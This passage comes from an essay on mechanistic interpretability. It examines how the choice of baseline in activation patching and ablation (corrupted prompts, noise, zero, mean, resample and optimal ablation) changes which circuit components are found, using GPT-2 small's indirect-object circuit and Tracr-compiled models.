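| Name movers | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Others | 5.5 | none |

Head 5.5 is an induction head, which in this circuit does much the same job as the duplicate-token heads. Zhang and Nanda also measured the effects by the probability of the correct name and by KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution with the clean one. This gave six set-ups for each choice of tokens to corrupt. With the second "John" corrupted, they found head 9.9 in four set-ups and the other two name movers in none. With the other names corrupted, they found all three name movers in five set-ups and no S-inhibition heads in any.

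A researcher who ran only the first experiment would report a circuit with one name mover, while someone who ran only the second would find the heads that copy the answer but none of the components that determine which name they copy.

The design of the corrupted prompts explains most of this. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", both names are still in the sentence, and the model's only mistake is which one it copies. Restoring an S-inhibition head has a large effect because it helps redirect the name movers to "Mary". When random names replace the first "John" and "Mary", the prompt no longer contains "Mary". The S-inhibition heads can redirect attention to where "Mary" used to be, but the name there is now "Alice" or "Bob". Only the name movers, whose clean outputs already contain "Mary", can restore the answer.

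### What each corrupted prompt traces

Heimersheim and Nanda classify corruptions of this task by what patching with each would reveal. The clean prompt has the names in the order "John and Mary … John", and the answer is "Mary".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What has changed | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names, but not the pattern | Where the model represents the names |
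| John and Mary … Mary | Which name repeats | The indirect object's name and position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The names trade places throughout | The indirect object's name but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name repeats | What is specific to the task, such as noticing a repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name, and none repeats | All the relevant components |

Zhang and Nanda's main corruption is the one in the second row. Their other one, "Alice and Bob … John", is close to the last row. This is compatible with their failure to find any S-inhibition heads, because Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing all the names for a different experiment, in which the researcher corrupts everything outside a proposed circuit and checks that the clean behaviour survives. Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time. For that kind of exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda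 recommend narrow changes, which help to show what each component responds to.

Wang and colleagues faced the same choice when they picked a reference set for mean ablation. An average over ordinary sentences of the task removes whatever varies among them, such as the particular names, and keeps whatever they share. Every such sentence repeats a name, so the average would preserve this repetition, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to detect. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template, to remove the repetition and keep the grammar.

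Both of Zhang and Nanda's name replacements produce ordinary English sentences, and the question "which heads identify the indirect object?" does not specify a baseline, yet the experiments gave different lists of heads. Pluralists need cases like this, but a defender of the privileged baseline can reasonably reply that each contrast shows part of a mechanism that does not itself depend on contrasts. No head received conflicting roles, and the lists fit together into the single mechanism that Wang and colleagues had already described.

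Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows how several contrasts can narrow down one role. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with those heads' outputs on two kinds of altered sentence. When the alteration changed the position that these heads signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the repeated name was different but stood in the same place, the figure was less than 8 per cent. It takes both results to show that these heads pass on the position of the repeated name, which supports the idea that a role is whatever explains all the effects. But the natural description of this role, "they pass on where the name stood rather than which name it was", itself contains a contrast.

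The choice of output measure also matters, as one would expect if effects have contrasts of their own. Zhang and Nanda missed the negative name mover 11.10 when they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and measured effects by probability. The corrupted model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so a head that lowers this probability could have little measurable effect. They found the head when they used the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

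### When the replacement breaks the mechanism

Corrupting a prompt with noise shows why pluralists should count only admissible contrasts. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the indirect object an average attention of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the two names swapped roles but the attention pattern was otherwise the same, so the mechanism was working normally on a different problem. When they instead added noise to the second "John", the name movers divided their attention between the indirect object (0.26) and the first mention of the subject (0.21).

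Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads in both kinds of corrupted run. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, the logit difference recovered to 1.04 after the name replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. They speculate that noise also damages other information that reaches the name movers, and that clean S-inhibition heads cannot correct this damage.

Noise also gave one head's effect the wrong sign. Head 0.10 is a duplicate-token head, and Wang and colleagues found evidence that it helps with the task. With noise, it appeared to harm performance, and the effect was clear when measured by probability or KL divergence. No such effect appeared when names were replaced instead. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy token vector directly, and its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappears. The measured effect is real relative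 to the noise baseline, but we can't infer from it what the head does when the model reads a sentence.

Noise therefore fails the test for an admissible contrast, because the later heads no longer work normally. Checking for this risks circularity. Zhang and Nanda call the sign of head 0.10 wrong because it conflicts with earlier results, which came from interventions with a different baseline. The attention test is safer, because it compares the name movers' behavior in the corrupted run with their behavior when nobody intervenes.

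An inadmissible baseline can still lead to the right heads. Zhang and Nanda found all three name movers with every measure when they added noise to the first "John" and "Mary", but only one of them, head 9.9, when they replaced those names and measured probability. A list of heads that matches the known circuit is therefore weak evidence that the baseline was good.

Replacing names does not guarantee admissibility either. A patched run combines one component's activation from one prompt with everything else from another, and the combination may never occur naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that have only two coordinates and fill a disc of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from a natural activation at (*r*, 0) and the second from another at (0, *r*) gives (*r*,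 *r*), which is about 1.4*r* from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also examined three common intervention methods in real models, and in all three the patched activations departed from the natural distribution.

They argue that such a departure can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix that maps some direction to zero, moving an activation in that direction does not change the layer's output. The move may still matter to someone who wants to explain the individual multiplications inside the layer.

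An intervention's departure from natural activations is harmful when it triggers a pathway that no natural input uses. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, then shifted activations from class B by the average difference between the classes. The network classified the shifted activations as A. But for one of the two class B activations, that decision came entirely from a hidden unit that is never active on natural inputs of class A, so the experiment appeared to confirm a mechanism that the network does not use. Grant and colleagues also show that the same patch can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

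They stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the researcher is making, and concede that they have no general method for detecting harmful ones. They recommend reporting how far patched activations depart from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts. This complicates the pluralist's account of which contrasts are admissible, because a contrast can be good enough to show that a head affects the answer but too unnatural to show how.

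### The state of the other components

*Noising* means patching a corrupted activation into a clean run, which is different from adding random noise. *Denoising* means patching a clean activation into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda use an AND circuit to show that the two can give different results even when both switch a component between the same two values. In their OR circuit, the results are reversed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a gate that sums its inputs. For all three gates, components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one.

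| Output | Noising A (B stays at 1) | Denoising A (B stays at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 |
| A OR B | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| A + B | falls from 2 to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |

Noising one component at a time finds both components, A and B, of an AND gate but neither component of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Both methods find both components of a sum. Switching A from 0 to 1 raises the output by B in the AND gate and by 1 − B in the OR gate, so its effect depends entirely on B. A full statement of the contrast must therefore include the state of everything else, which the model's input sets.

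Another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuits shows that the result of a denoising test can also depend on the corrupted prompt. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to produce "Prize". If random words replace both words, restoring the head's output does not restore "Prize", since the neuron still lacks "Peace". If a random word replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head's output is enough to restore "Prize".

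Something similar happens with the S-inhibition heads. They supply information about where to attend, but the model also needs the right name in the prompt to give the answer. Replacing the second "John" corrupts only that information, so restoring it brings back the answer. Replacing the other two names also removes the right name, so the same test misses the heads. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. They warn that neither result implies the other.

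### Backup heads

OR gates also occur in real networks. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the task to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, had taken over. Before the knockout, four of these closely resembled the name movers, while the others attended differently, for example equally to both names or mainly to the subject. Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation arose from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network.

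*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that head 10.6, one of the eight backup heads, directly contributes +0.07 to the difference between the two names in the intact model and +0.21 once the main name movers are removed. Even in the intact model, 29 per cent of the head's attention from the last token goes to the indirect object. *ObserverBench* (2026) also reproduces the backup behaviour by mean-ablating whole groups of heads, with the mean taken over prompts of the same template.

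*MURANO* provides the sharpest contrast between two baselines. When it replaced each head's final output, one head at a time, with the output from a corrupted prompt, the three name movers lowered the logit difference more than any other heads did. When it replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference barely moved, going from 3.484 to 3.520. *MURANO* rightly concludes that the ablation does not show that the name movers are necessary. The ablation does not show that they are idle either, since the rest of the network may have responded to their absence. The experiments differ in both the baseline and the number of heads replaced at once, so they cannot show which of these explains the different results.

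Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these cases to an old problem for counterfactual theories of causation. In *overdetermination*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if either rock had been missing, so neither rock seems to be a cause. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption, because an active name mover suppresses the backup head's contribution.

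Mueller holds that ordinary ablation would find the preempting cause but miss the one in reserve. But it would find the preempting cause only if the reserve compensated incompletely. Heimersheim and Nanda think that compensation is usually incomplete, and cite a study in which backup components made up about 70 per cent of what was lost. If the backup were perfect, ablating the main component would change nothing, and researchers would miss it too. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each head's *direct* effect on the output, using path patching, which keeps other heads from responding.

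Mueller recommends testing components in both directions, by removing an activation where it normally occurs and inserting it where it does not, and counting a component as a cause if either test changes the behaviour. This would detect both parts of an OR gate or an AND gate. The advice fits contrast pluralism, since it doesn't require a single correct test. Mueller also gives two reasons to worry less about missed causes. Nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and causes in neural networks usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect. But researchers often keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, such as Zhang and Nanda's two standard deviations, so they can still miss components with small effects.

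Wang and colleagues had met the same difficulty when checking their own circuit. A circuit containing only one of two redundant paths can perform a task as well as the full model, so they also required their circuit to keep matching the model when they knocked out the same heads in both. It passed when they chose the heads at random or a class at a time. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's logit difference and the model's differ by up to 3.09, which is most of the full model's original logit difference of 3.56.

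A single knockout cannot show whether the backup heads switch on or react in proportion to the change in their input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes an experiment that swaps name movers 9.6 and 9.9 at seven strengths, from a quarter of the full swap to four times it, with 300 pairs of prompts at each strength. Ten heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond to the change, and ten heads in layer 8 or earlier serve as controls because the change cannot reach them. But measuring the whole response curve requires some activations that the network would never reach by itself. A swap at four times its normal strength pushes the name movers well beyond their activations on either prompt, so the stronger swaps may well fail the test of admissibility.

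### One circuit for each prompt

Recent papers differ in how much weight they give to the choice of corrupted prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses two kinds, one that changes the label of the right answer and one that changes its content. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses only one kind for indirect object identification, the same exchange of names that Zhang and Nanda used when they missed two of the three name movers.

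*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses no corrupted prompts. Its method, ACC++, starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and looks for what made each one attend where it did. It breaks the head's input into contributions from earlier components and removes the most influential ones until the attention falls below a threshold. It then does the same for the earlier heads it finds. This gives a separate circuit for each prompt, so prompts that earlier studies averaged together can be compared.

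The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clean groups according to the order of the names. In ABBA prompts, the indirect object comes first, as in "Mary and John … John". In BABA prompts, it comes second (*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, 2026). The circuits in Pythia-160M fell into more and smaller groups, which followed the wording of the templates. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that some of the instability in published circuits reflects real differences between templates.

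Name mover 9.9 was active in both groups in GPT-2 small, but it received very different signals. In the BABA example, four heads marked the indirect object with a feature that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair", and 9.9 attended to the name with that mark. In ABBA prompts the indirect object comes first, so this cannot work, and 9.9 depended on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model generated the labels, which Franco and colleagues consider suggestive rather than conclusive. About 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that passed their statistical test.

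This supports the privileged-baseline view in one respect. Head 9.9 moves the indirect object to the output for both name orders, so its role is stable at that level of description, and the differences are in what controls it. But we can state the role of an upstream head that marks "the second item" only for prompts in which being second matters.

ACC++ still relies on contrasts, although it doesn't use corrupted prompts. It counts a signal as part of the circuit if removing it would lower a head's attention far enough, so the baseline is the same input without that signal. The effect contrast also changes, from the model giving one answer rather than another to a head attending to a token rather than not. ACC++ removes a single direction of the input, which is a smaller disturbance than zeroing a whole head. When Franco and colleagues tested such removals in a full run, the residual stream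 kept nearly its original direction and length. But the threshold for how much attention counts as "attending" is a heuristic that they set separately for each model and dataset, and they leave a more principled rule to future work.

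## A compiled transformer with two correct circuits

Nobody can check a proposed circuit for GPT-2 small against a known correct answer, because nobody wrote the algorithm that the model runs. One way around this is to write an algorithm first and build a network from it. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) is a compiler that does this by translating a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer.

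The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that acts on each token separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that gathers information from other tokens becomes an attention head. Tracr gives every variable in the program its own coordinates in the residual stream, so a researcher can read the variables directly.

One of the example programs outputs, at each token, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter "x". It has three steps:

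1. Mark each token with 1 if it is an "x" and with 0 if it is not.
2. For each token, select all the tokens whose position is no later than its own.
3. Average the marks of the selected tokens.

On the input "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model has two layers with one attention head each. The first layer's MLP carries out step 1, and the second layer's head (head 1.0) carries out steps 2 and 3. The other head and the other MLP do nothing, and are there only because every layer has to have a head and an MLP.

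Head 1.0 needs both the marks from the MLP and the tokens' positions, which it gets directly from the model's input. Researchers who agreed on every detail of this program disagreed about whether the direct connection from the input belongs to the circuit.

### One edge, in or out

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used this model to test ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. ACDC treats a network as a graph whose *edges* are the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Working backwards from the network's output, it replaces the activation on each edge with the one from a corrupted prompt and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than some threshold. ACDC did badly on the compiled model with corrupted activations, but it recovered the expected circuit perfectly,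 at any threshold above zero, when it replaced activations with zeros.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain why in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Head 1.0 uses only each token's position from the input edge, and the positions are the same for every prompt. Resampling therefore replaces them with identical values and changes nothing. The edge is outside the circuit by that test, but inside it when the edge is zeroed, because zeroing destroys the positions.

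The program is simple enough to work out the outputs by hand:

| Activation on the input edge | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| From another prompt | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Zeros | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Its own, with the four positions in reverse order | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

With zeros, the head weights all the tokens equally, so it averages over the four letters and a marker that Tracr puts at the start. Two of these five tokens are "x". The last row is a variant of a method used by Conmy and colleagues, who found that components that depend only on position dropped out of their circuits unless they randomised the positions in the corrupted data. In the table, reversing the order makes the head treat the last token as the first, so it averages over that token alone and outputs 1.

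Conmy and colleagues took the circuit that zeroing requires as the ground truth, but searched for it mostly with corrupted activations. Miller and colleagues instead took the circuit that resampling requires as the ground truth. They repeated the search with ACDC; Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts of the network it can switch off; and Head Importance Scoring, which estimates each part's effect from gradients. All three now recovered the circuit perfectly, both for this model and for a second one that reverses lists.

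That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithms look for edges that matter under resampling, and the new ground truth consists of exactly those edges. Miller and colleagues also changed the second and third algorithms to work on edges instead of whole components, which may account for part of the improvement. But the experiment does show that the algorithms originally searched well, but for a different circuit from the one used as the ground truth.

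Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself determine an optimal circuit. The researcher also has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task, and does so by choosing an ablation, knowingly or not. This is a very clear example for contrast pluralists, because the question "Which connections does this model use to compute the proportion?" doesn't specify a baseline, and its two answers come from the same fully understood network.

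### The part that varies and the part that does not

The same thing happens in any network. Let *a(x)* be a component's activation on prompt *x*. We can always write it as

*a(x)* = *c* + *v(x)*

where *c* is the component's average over a dataset and *v(x)* is whatever is left, which averages to zero. Suppose the output depends linearly on the activation, and let the vector *w* give the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. The three common baselines then measure different things:

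- Zero ablation: *w·c* + *w·v(x)*
- Mean ablation: *w·v(x)*
- Resample ablation with prompt *x′*: *w·v(x)* − *w·v(x′)*

Zeroing measures the effect of both parts of the activation, while mean ablation measures only the effect of the part that varies. Their effects differ by *w·c*, which is the same for every prompt. Resampling compares the varying parts on two prompts. Averaging its effect over every *x′* in the dataset gives the mean-ablation effect again, because the varying part averages to zero.

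An invented model with three components illustrates the consequences. Each component writes one number, the output is their sum, and the dataset has two prompts, P and Q. The last three columns give the effects on prompt P.

| Component | On P | On Q | Zero | Mean | Resample from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal | 3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Mixed | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

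The signal component ranks last under zeroing and first under the other two baselines. The constant component is in the circuit only under zeroing. The direction of an effect can also change with the baseline. On prompt Q, zeroing the mixed component lowers the output by 1, so the component seems to raise the output. Replacing its activation with the average raises the output by 2, so the component seems to lower it.

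The input edge in the compiled model behaves like the constant component. Its activation varies because it also carries the identity of each letter, but head 1.0 doesn't use the coordinates that encode it. So *v(x)* is not zero, but it has no effect on the head.

Real networks are nonlinear, so averaged resampling and mean ablation can give different results. Suppose the signal component is 3 on one prompt and −3 on the other, and the output is its square, which is 9 on both. Swapping in the activation from the other prompt has no effect, but the average activation is 0, so mean ablation lowers the output from 9 to 0. If averaged resampling and mean ablation disagree over the same dataset, something downstream must be nonlinear.

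Sometimes average activations are enough to produce the whole behaviour. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) looked for circuits in a transformer trained on symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits some data. For addition and multiplication, mean patching gave circuits with no components, which the paper excluded as trivial. Perhaps the averages already contained the information that the formula needed an addition or a multiplication.

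### Circuits trained into a network

Lindner and colleagues warn that success on compiled models is a minimum requirement. Compiled weights are mostly zeros, and each variable has its own coordinates, so a method may succeed on a compiled model and fail on a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to follow compiled programs. They assigned each component of the compiled model to a component of the new one. During training they swapped in activations from other inputs and penalised the new network whenever it responded differently from the compiled one. They also penalised it if a swap in an unassigned component changed the answer.

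They then tested the sixteen main networks with three baselines. The figures below are the proportions of test cases in which the intervention changed the output.

| Network and component | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x", largest effect outside the circuit | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Spam detector, components in the circuit | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Spam detector, largest effect outside the circuit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

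In the spam detector, zeroing the components that do the computation has no effect, but zeroing a component with no assigned role has some effect. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation may be as unreliable as many researchers think.

The constant-plus-varying split suggests that both readings describe the same fact. The second penalty discourages unassigned components from doing anything that varies between inputs, but a component that writes the same vector every time is not penalized. Gupta and colleagues point this out, and they found that most of the outside components with large zeroing effects had very low variance, though they left some exceptions for later work. So the known circuit in each of these networks is the circuit relative to resampling, the baseline used during training. Training with zeroing instead of swaps would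 have produced networks with a different kind of known circuit.

The state of the other components also matters here. In the "x" network, hardly any outside component had an effect when mean-ablated alone. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced all of them with their averages at once, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct value, although 84 per cent stayed within 0.25.

If the known circuit is relative to resampling, methods that use resampling should be best at finding it. The evidence is mixed. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a network with a known circuit for indirect object identification. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it. One fast method, which estimates effects from gradients, scored 0.73 with corrupted prompts and 0.78 with averages, while a random ranking scored 0.44. Measuring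 each edge's effect exactly, with corrupted prompts, scored only 0.28, perhaps because the computation required forced them to use fewer examples. In GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the true circuit, they could only check how closely each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour when corrupted activations replaced everything else. Corrupted prompts did much better than averages on that test, as they had expected, because the search and the test then used the same baseline. One network and a gap of 0.05 are weak evidence, but corrupted prompts had a clear advantage only where the score itself was computed with corrupted activations.

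Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) ran the newest test of this kind in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, using 16 networks with known circuits and corrupted activations throughout. When each method could keep no more edges than the true circuit has, even the best one found a median of 59 per cent of the true edges. The perfect recovery that Miller and colleagues report is therefore due in large part to the simplicity of compiled models. Tan and colleagues also found that one method was better than another at identifying the true edges but worse at matching the full model's output, because a set of edges can preserve the behaviour without containing the known circuit.

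### Does "this component matters" say anything?

The compiled model makes pluralism look sensible, but it also makes an objection easy to state. For a fixed input, the response function *f* gives the output *f(a′)* when a component's activation is *a′*. If the actual activation is *a₀*, its effect relative to baseline *a′* is *f(a₀)* − *f(a′)*.

- Unless *f* is completely flat, some baseline gives the component an effect.
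- The baseline *a′* = *a₀* always gives an effect of zero.
- If *f* is continuous, every effect size between zero and the largest one is available from some baseline.

So nearly every component matters relative to some baseline, and no component matters relative to all of them. A researcher who can choose any baseline can reach either verdict about nearly any component and more or less choose the size of the effect, so the claim "this component matters" seems empty.

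The MLP in the second layer of the compiled model is idle and writes zeros on every input. If a researcher replaces its output with a vector that has 0.3 in the coordinate where the model stores its answer, every answer rises by 0.3. The MLP therefore has a large effect relative to that baseline, even though it does nothing in the model.

The first of three replies is that a claim can still be false once its contrast is fixed. "Replacing the input edge's activation with one from another prompt changes the answer" is false of the compiled model, however it is worded. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) also makes claims with a fixed contrast, since it tests every circuit by giving the edges outside it their activations from a corrupted prompt. It states that its edge counts do not imply that a circuit would work if everything else were set to zero. Under mean ablation, its circuits for completing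 Python documentation scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third, which gives this warning some support.

This answers the objection that contrastive claims have no content, but a researcher could still try ten baselines and report only the one that gives a large effect. The resulting claim would be true but wouldn't show anything special about the component, which is a reason to also report the effects of randomly chosen components of the same size.

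According to the second reply, researchers can choose any baseline, but their results must be consistent with each other because they all come from one response function. In the invented Colosseum example, using the Louvre activation as the baseline gave an effect of 6 and using zeros gave an effect of 2, so changing the Louvre activation to zeros must raise the logit difference by 4. Any other result would mean that someone had made a mistake.

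This is a good reply to anyone who thinks pluralism lets a component have any role we like, but it does not help us decide which points on the response function are worth measuring. The 0.3 baseline for the idle MLP is also on that function.

The third reply, that only admissible contrasts count, is the one that deals with the idle MLP. The MLP's output is always a vector of zeros, so the only admissible baseline is its actual value, and its effect is zero. Conmy and colleagues report a similar argument for using activations from other prompts, that zeros and averages take a model too far from the activations it could actually have. But they say they prefer this method because more projects had used it.

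But admissibility also threatens the pluralists' best example. No token in the compiled model ever lacks a position, so zeroing the input edge is inadmissible as well. If we exclude it, only the resampling circuit is left, and a defender of a privileged baseline can say that the second "correct circuit" came from a faulty intervention.

Pluralists can point to the version with the positions reversed. It contains only positions the network normally uses, and the head still selects tokens and averages their marks in the usual way, but it selects the wrong tokens. However, the fourth token never has the first position in an actual prompt. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether a realistic value has to be realistic for its place in the prompt.

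The strict reading, though, gives no role to anything that stays constant. Head 1.0 cannot select earlier tokens without position information, as the program's second line shows, yet on the strict reading the connection that supplies this information has no role. The same reasoning made ideal blood pressure irrelevant to survival in Hitchcock's example. To avoid this result, a defender has to admit a second baseline for questions about what the network *needs*, as opposed to what makes its answers differ. The defender can still say that each question has one right baseline, but the result is a set of baselines indexed by question, and a pluralist who counts only admissible contrasts might accept the same set.

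### The response function as the real role

A reader may think that both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. Hitchcock's drug example suggests that a component's real causal role is its whole response function, which needs no baseline. Pluralism would then be true only of our summaries of that function.

The compiled model is one of the few cases where we can write the function down. For any assignment of positions to tokens, head 1.0 outputs at each token the average mark of the tokens whose position is no later than that token's own. With zeros, which give no token a position, it averages over all the tokens and the start marker. These two rules imply every row of the table above. Someone who knows them would learn nothing more from being told which circuit is correct, just as Hitchcock's doctor would gain nothing from learning which dose is neutral.

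A component's response function cannot be its whole role, however. In the invented model with three components, the output is the sum of three numbers, so raising any of them by 1 raises the output by 1. All three response functions are therefore the same straight line, shifted up or down, even though the components behave very differently, with one staying constant and another changing sign.

The same is true of ordinary transformers, where heads in the same layer add their outputs to the same stream and later layers receive only the total. If head A writes *a*, head B writes *b*, and *r* is everything else in the stream, the output is *g(r + a + b)* for some function *g*. Overwriting A with *a′* gives *g(r + b + a′)*, and overwriting B with *b′* gives *g(r + a + b′)*. As functions of the replacement value, these differ only by a shift in input. The response function therefore describes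 how the rest of the network reacts to what is added at that point in the stream, and gives almost no information about which component added it.

To tell the heads apart, we have to include in each head's role the activations it produces on each prompt. A name mover and a negative name mover in the same layer would differ because they write different vectors, and the later layers treat a given vector the same way whichever head wrote it. The full role then consists of what the component writes on each input and what the rest of the network does with anything written there. Specifying this role still requires no baseline, but it comes close to describing the whole network in terms of one component.

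Reporting a response function still leaves us to choose its domain. A response function over all possible vectors includes responses to many meaningless ones. The compiled model's response to the input edge is flat if we restrict the domain to the activations that the edge carries at each position in real prompts, but not if we add the other orders of positions. Any reported response function will cover only a chosen range, just as a norm of reaction covers only some environments.

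Pluralists who accept this pair as the real role must give up their boldest claim, because a component then has a causal role that exists without a contrast. Only short summaries of that role, such as an effect size, a verdict that a head matters, or a list of edges, remain relative to a contrast. The remaining relativity is still important, because a circuit is a list of edges, and the two lists for the compiled model stay different however well we understand the head.

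Less of the privileged-baseline view survives. The response function preserves the view's attraction, that a component's role is a fact about the network, but it doesn't single out any point as the baseline. Anyone who wants a privileged baseline has to justify it by something other than the network's causal structure, such as the purpose of the measurement or how much a replacement harms the model's performance.

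## Optimal ablation as a candidate for the one right baseline

The most developed way to justify a privileged baseline is Li and Janson's *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component's output with the least harmful constant. They derive it by asking what best performance the model could have achieved on a task without that component.

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson give each part of the question a definite meaning. "Performance" is the average loss over a dataset *D* of prompts, where the loss (usually KL divergence) measures how far the ablated model's predictions depart from the full model's. "The model" means that the researcher changes this component and nothing else. "Without this component" means that the replacement carries no information about the prompt. Zeros, an average, and the activation from a randomly drawn prompt all meet this condition. The activation from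 a matched corrupted prompt does not, because that prompt shares most of its words with the original. Finally, "best" means the lowest loss that any such replacement allows. In the notation used earlier, the optimal constant is

*a\** = argmin over *a* of E[ L( M(x | do(c = a)), M(x) ) ]

where E is the average over prompts *x* from *D*. The component's importance is the loss that remains when its activation is *a\**.

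No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower expected loss than optimal ablation. If the replacement is drawn at random, its expected loss is the average of the losses of the constants that might be drawn, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. So a component's importance under optimal ablation is never higher than under zero, mean or resample ablation.

*a\** has no general formula, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. They start from the component's average activation and repeatedly adjust it to lower the loss on a small batch of prompts. If the output depends linearly on the activation and the loss is squared distance, the average is already optimal, so mean ablation is a special case of optimal ablation. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives an approximate formula for pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller. The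 formula averages the component's activations, giving more weight to inputs where the loss curves more sharply, and adds a correction for the slope of the loss.

The argument for choosing the *least* harmful constant rests on the distinction between deleting the information a component carried and inserting false information. Li and Janson call the second *spoofing*. It can make the later layers treat the prompt as a different one or contradict information from other components. Li and Janson imagine a classifier that answers A to one input and B to another, and relies on a single component to distinguish them. If that component's information is removed and the later layers respond sensibly, the model gives each answer a probability of one half, and its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher inserts the activation from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability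 of one, and its loss is infinite.

Every replacement that ignores the prompt deletes all the information the component carries about it, so if one replacement does more harm than another, the extra harm must be spoofing. This part of the argument is sound, but the harm done by the best constant may still include spoofing, as Li and Janson say. Suppose the classifier's later layers can only ever be certain of A or certain of B. Then every constant makes the model mistake one input for the other, because no activation leaves those layers uncertain. A component that normally sends precise information about the input may well be like this, so that any constant put in its place would mislead the later layers.

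Spoofing also sorts interventions differently from the idea of an admissible contrast. Li and Janson point out that the activations in a layer nearly determine one another, so almost any intervention on one of them creates a combination that never occurs naturally. They don't object to this if the later layers respond as they would have without the intervention, but they do object to a natural activation from another prompt if it makes the model treat one prompt as the other. A pluralist would admit the second kind of intervention and might well exclude the first.

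### Component importance, circuits and facts

Li and Janson tested the method on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They separately ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Their corrupted prompts kept the sentence and replaced the names with random distinct ones.

| Baseline | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with corrupted prompts |
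|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The proof already guaranteed that the optimal constant would beat the first three baselines, so its low loss is no evidence that it is the right one. The experiment does show how large the gap is, and if Li and Janson's argument is correct, most of the harm that researchers had measured with zeros, averages and random prompts was spoofing. The rank correlation is better evidence, because nothing guaranteed that the optimal constant's ranking of the components would be the closest to that of the corrupted prompts. But it supports optimal ablation only for someone who already trusts corrupted prompts.

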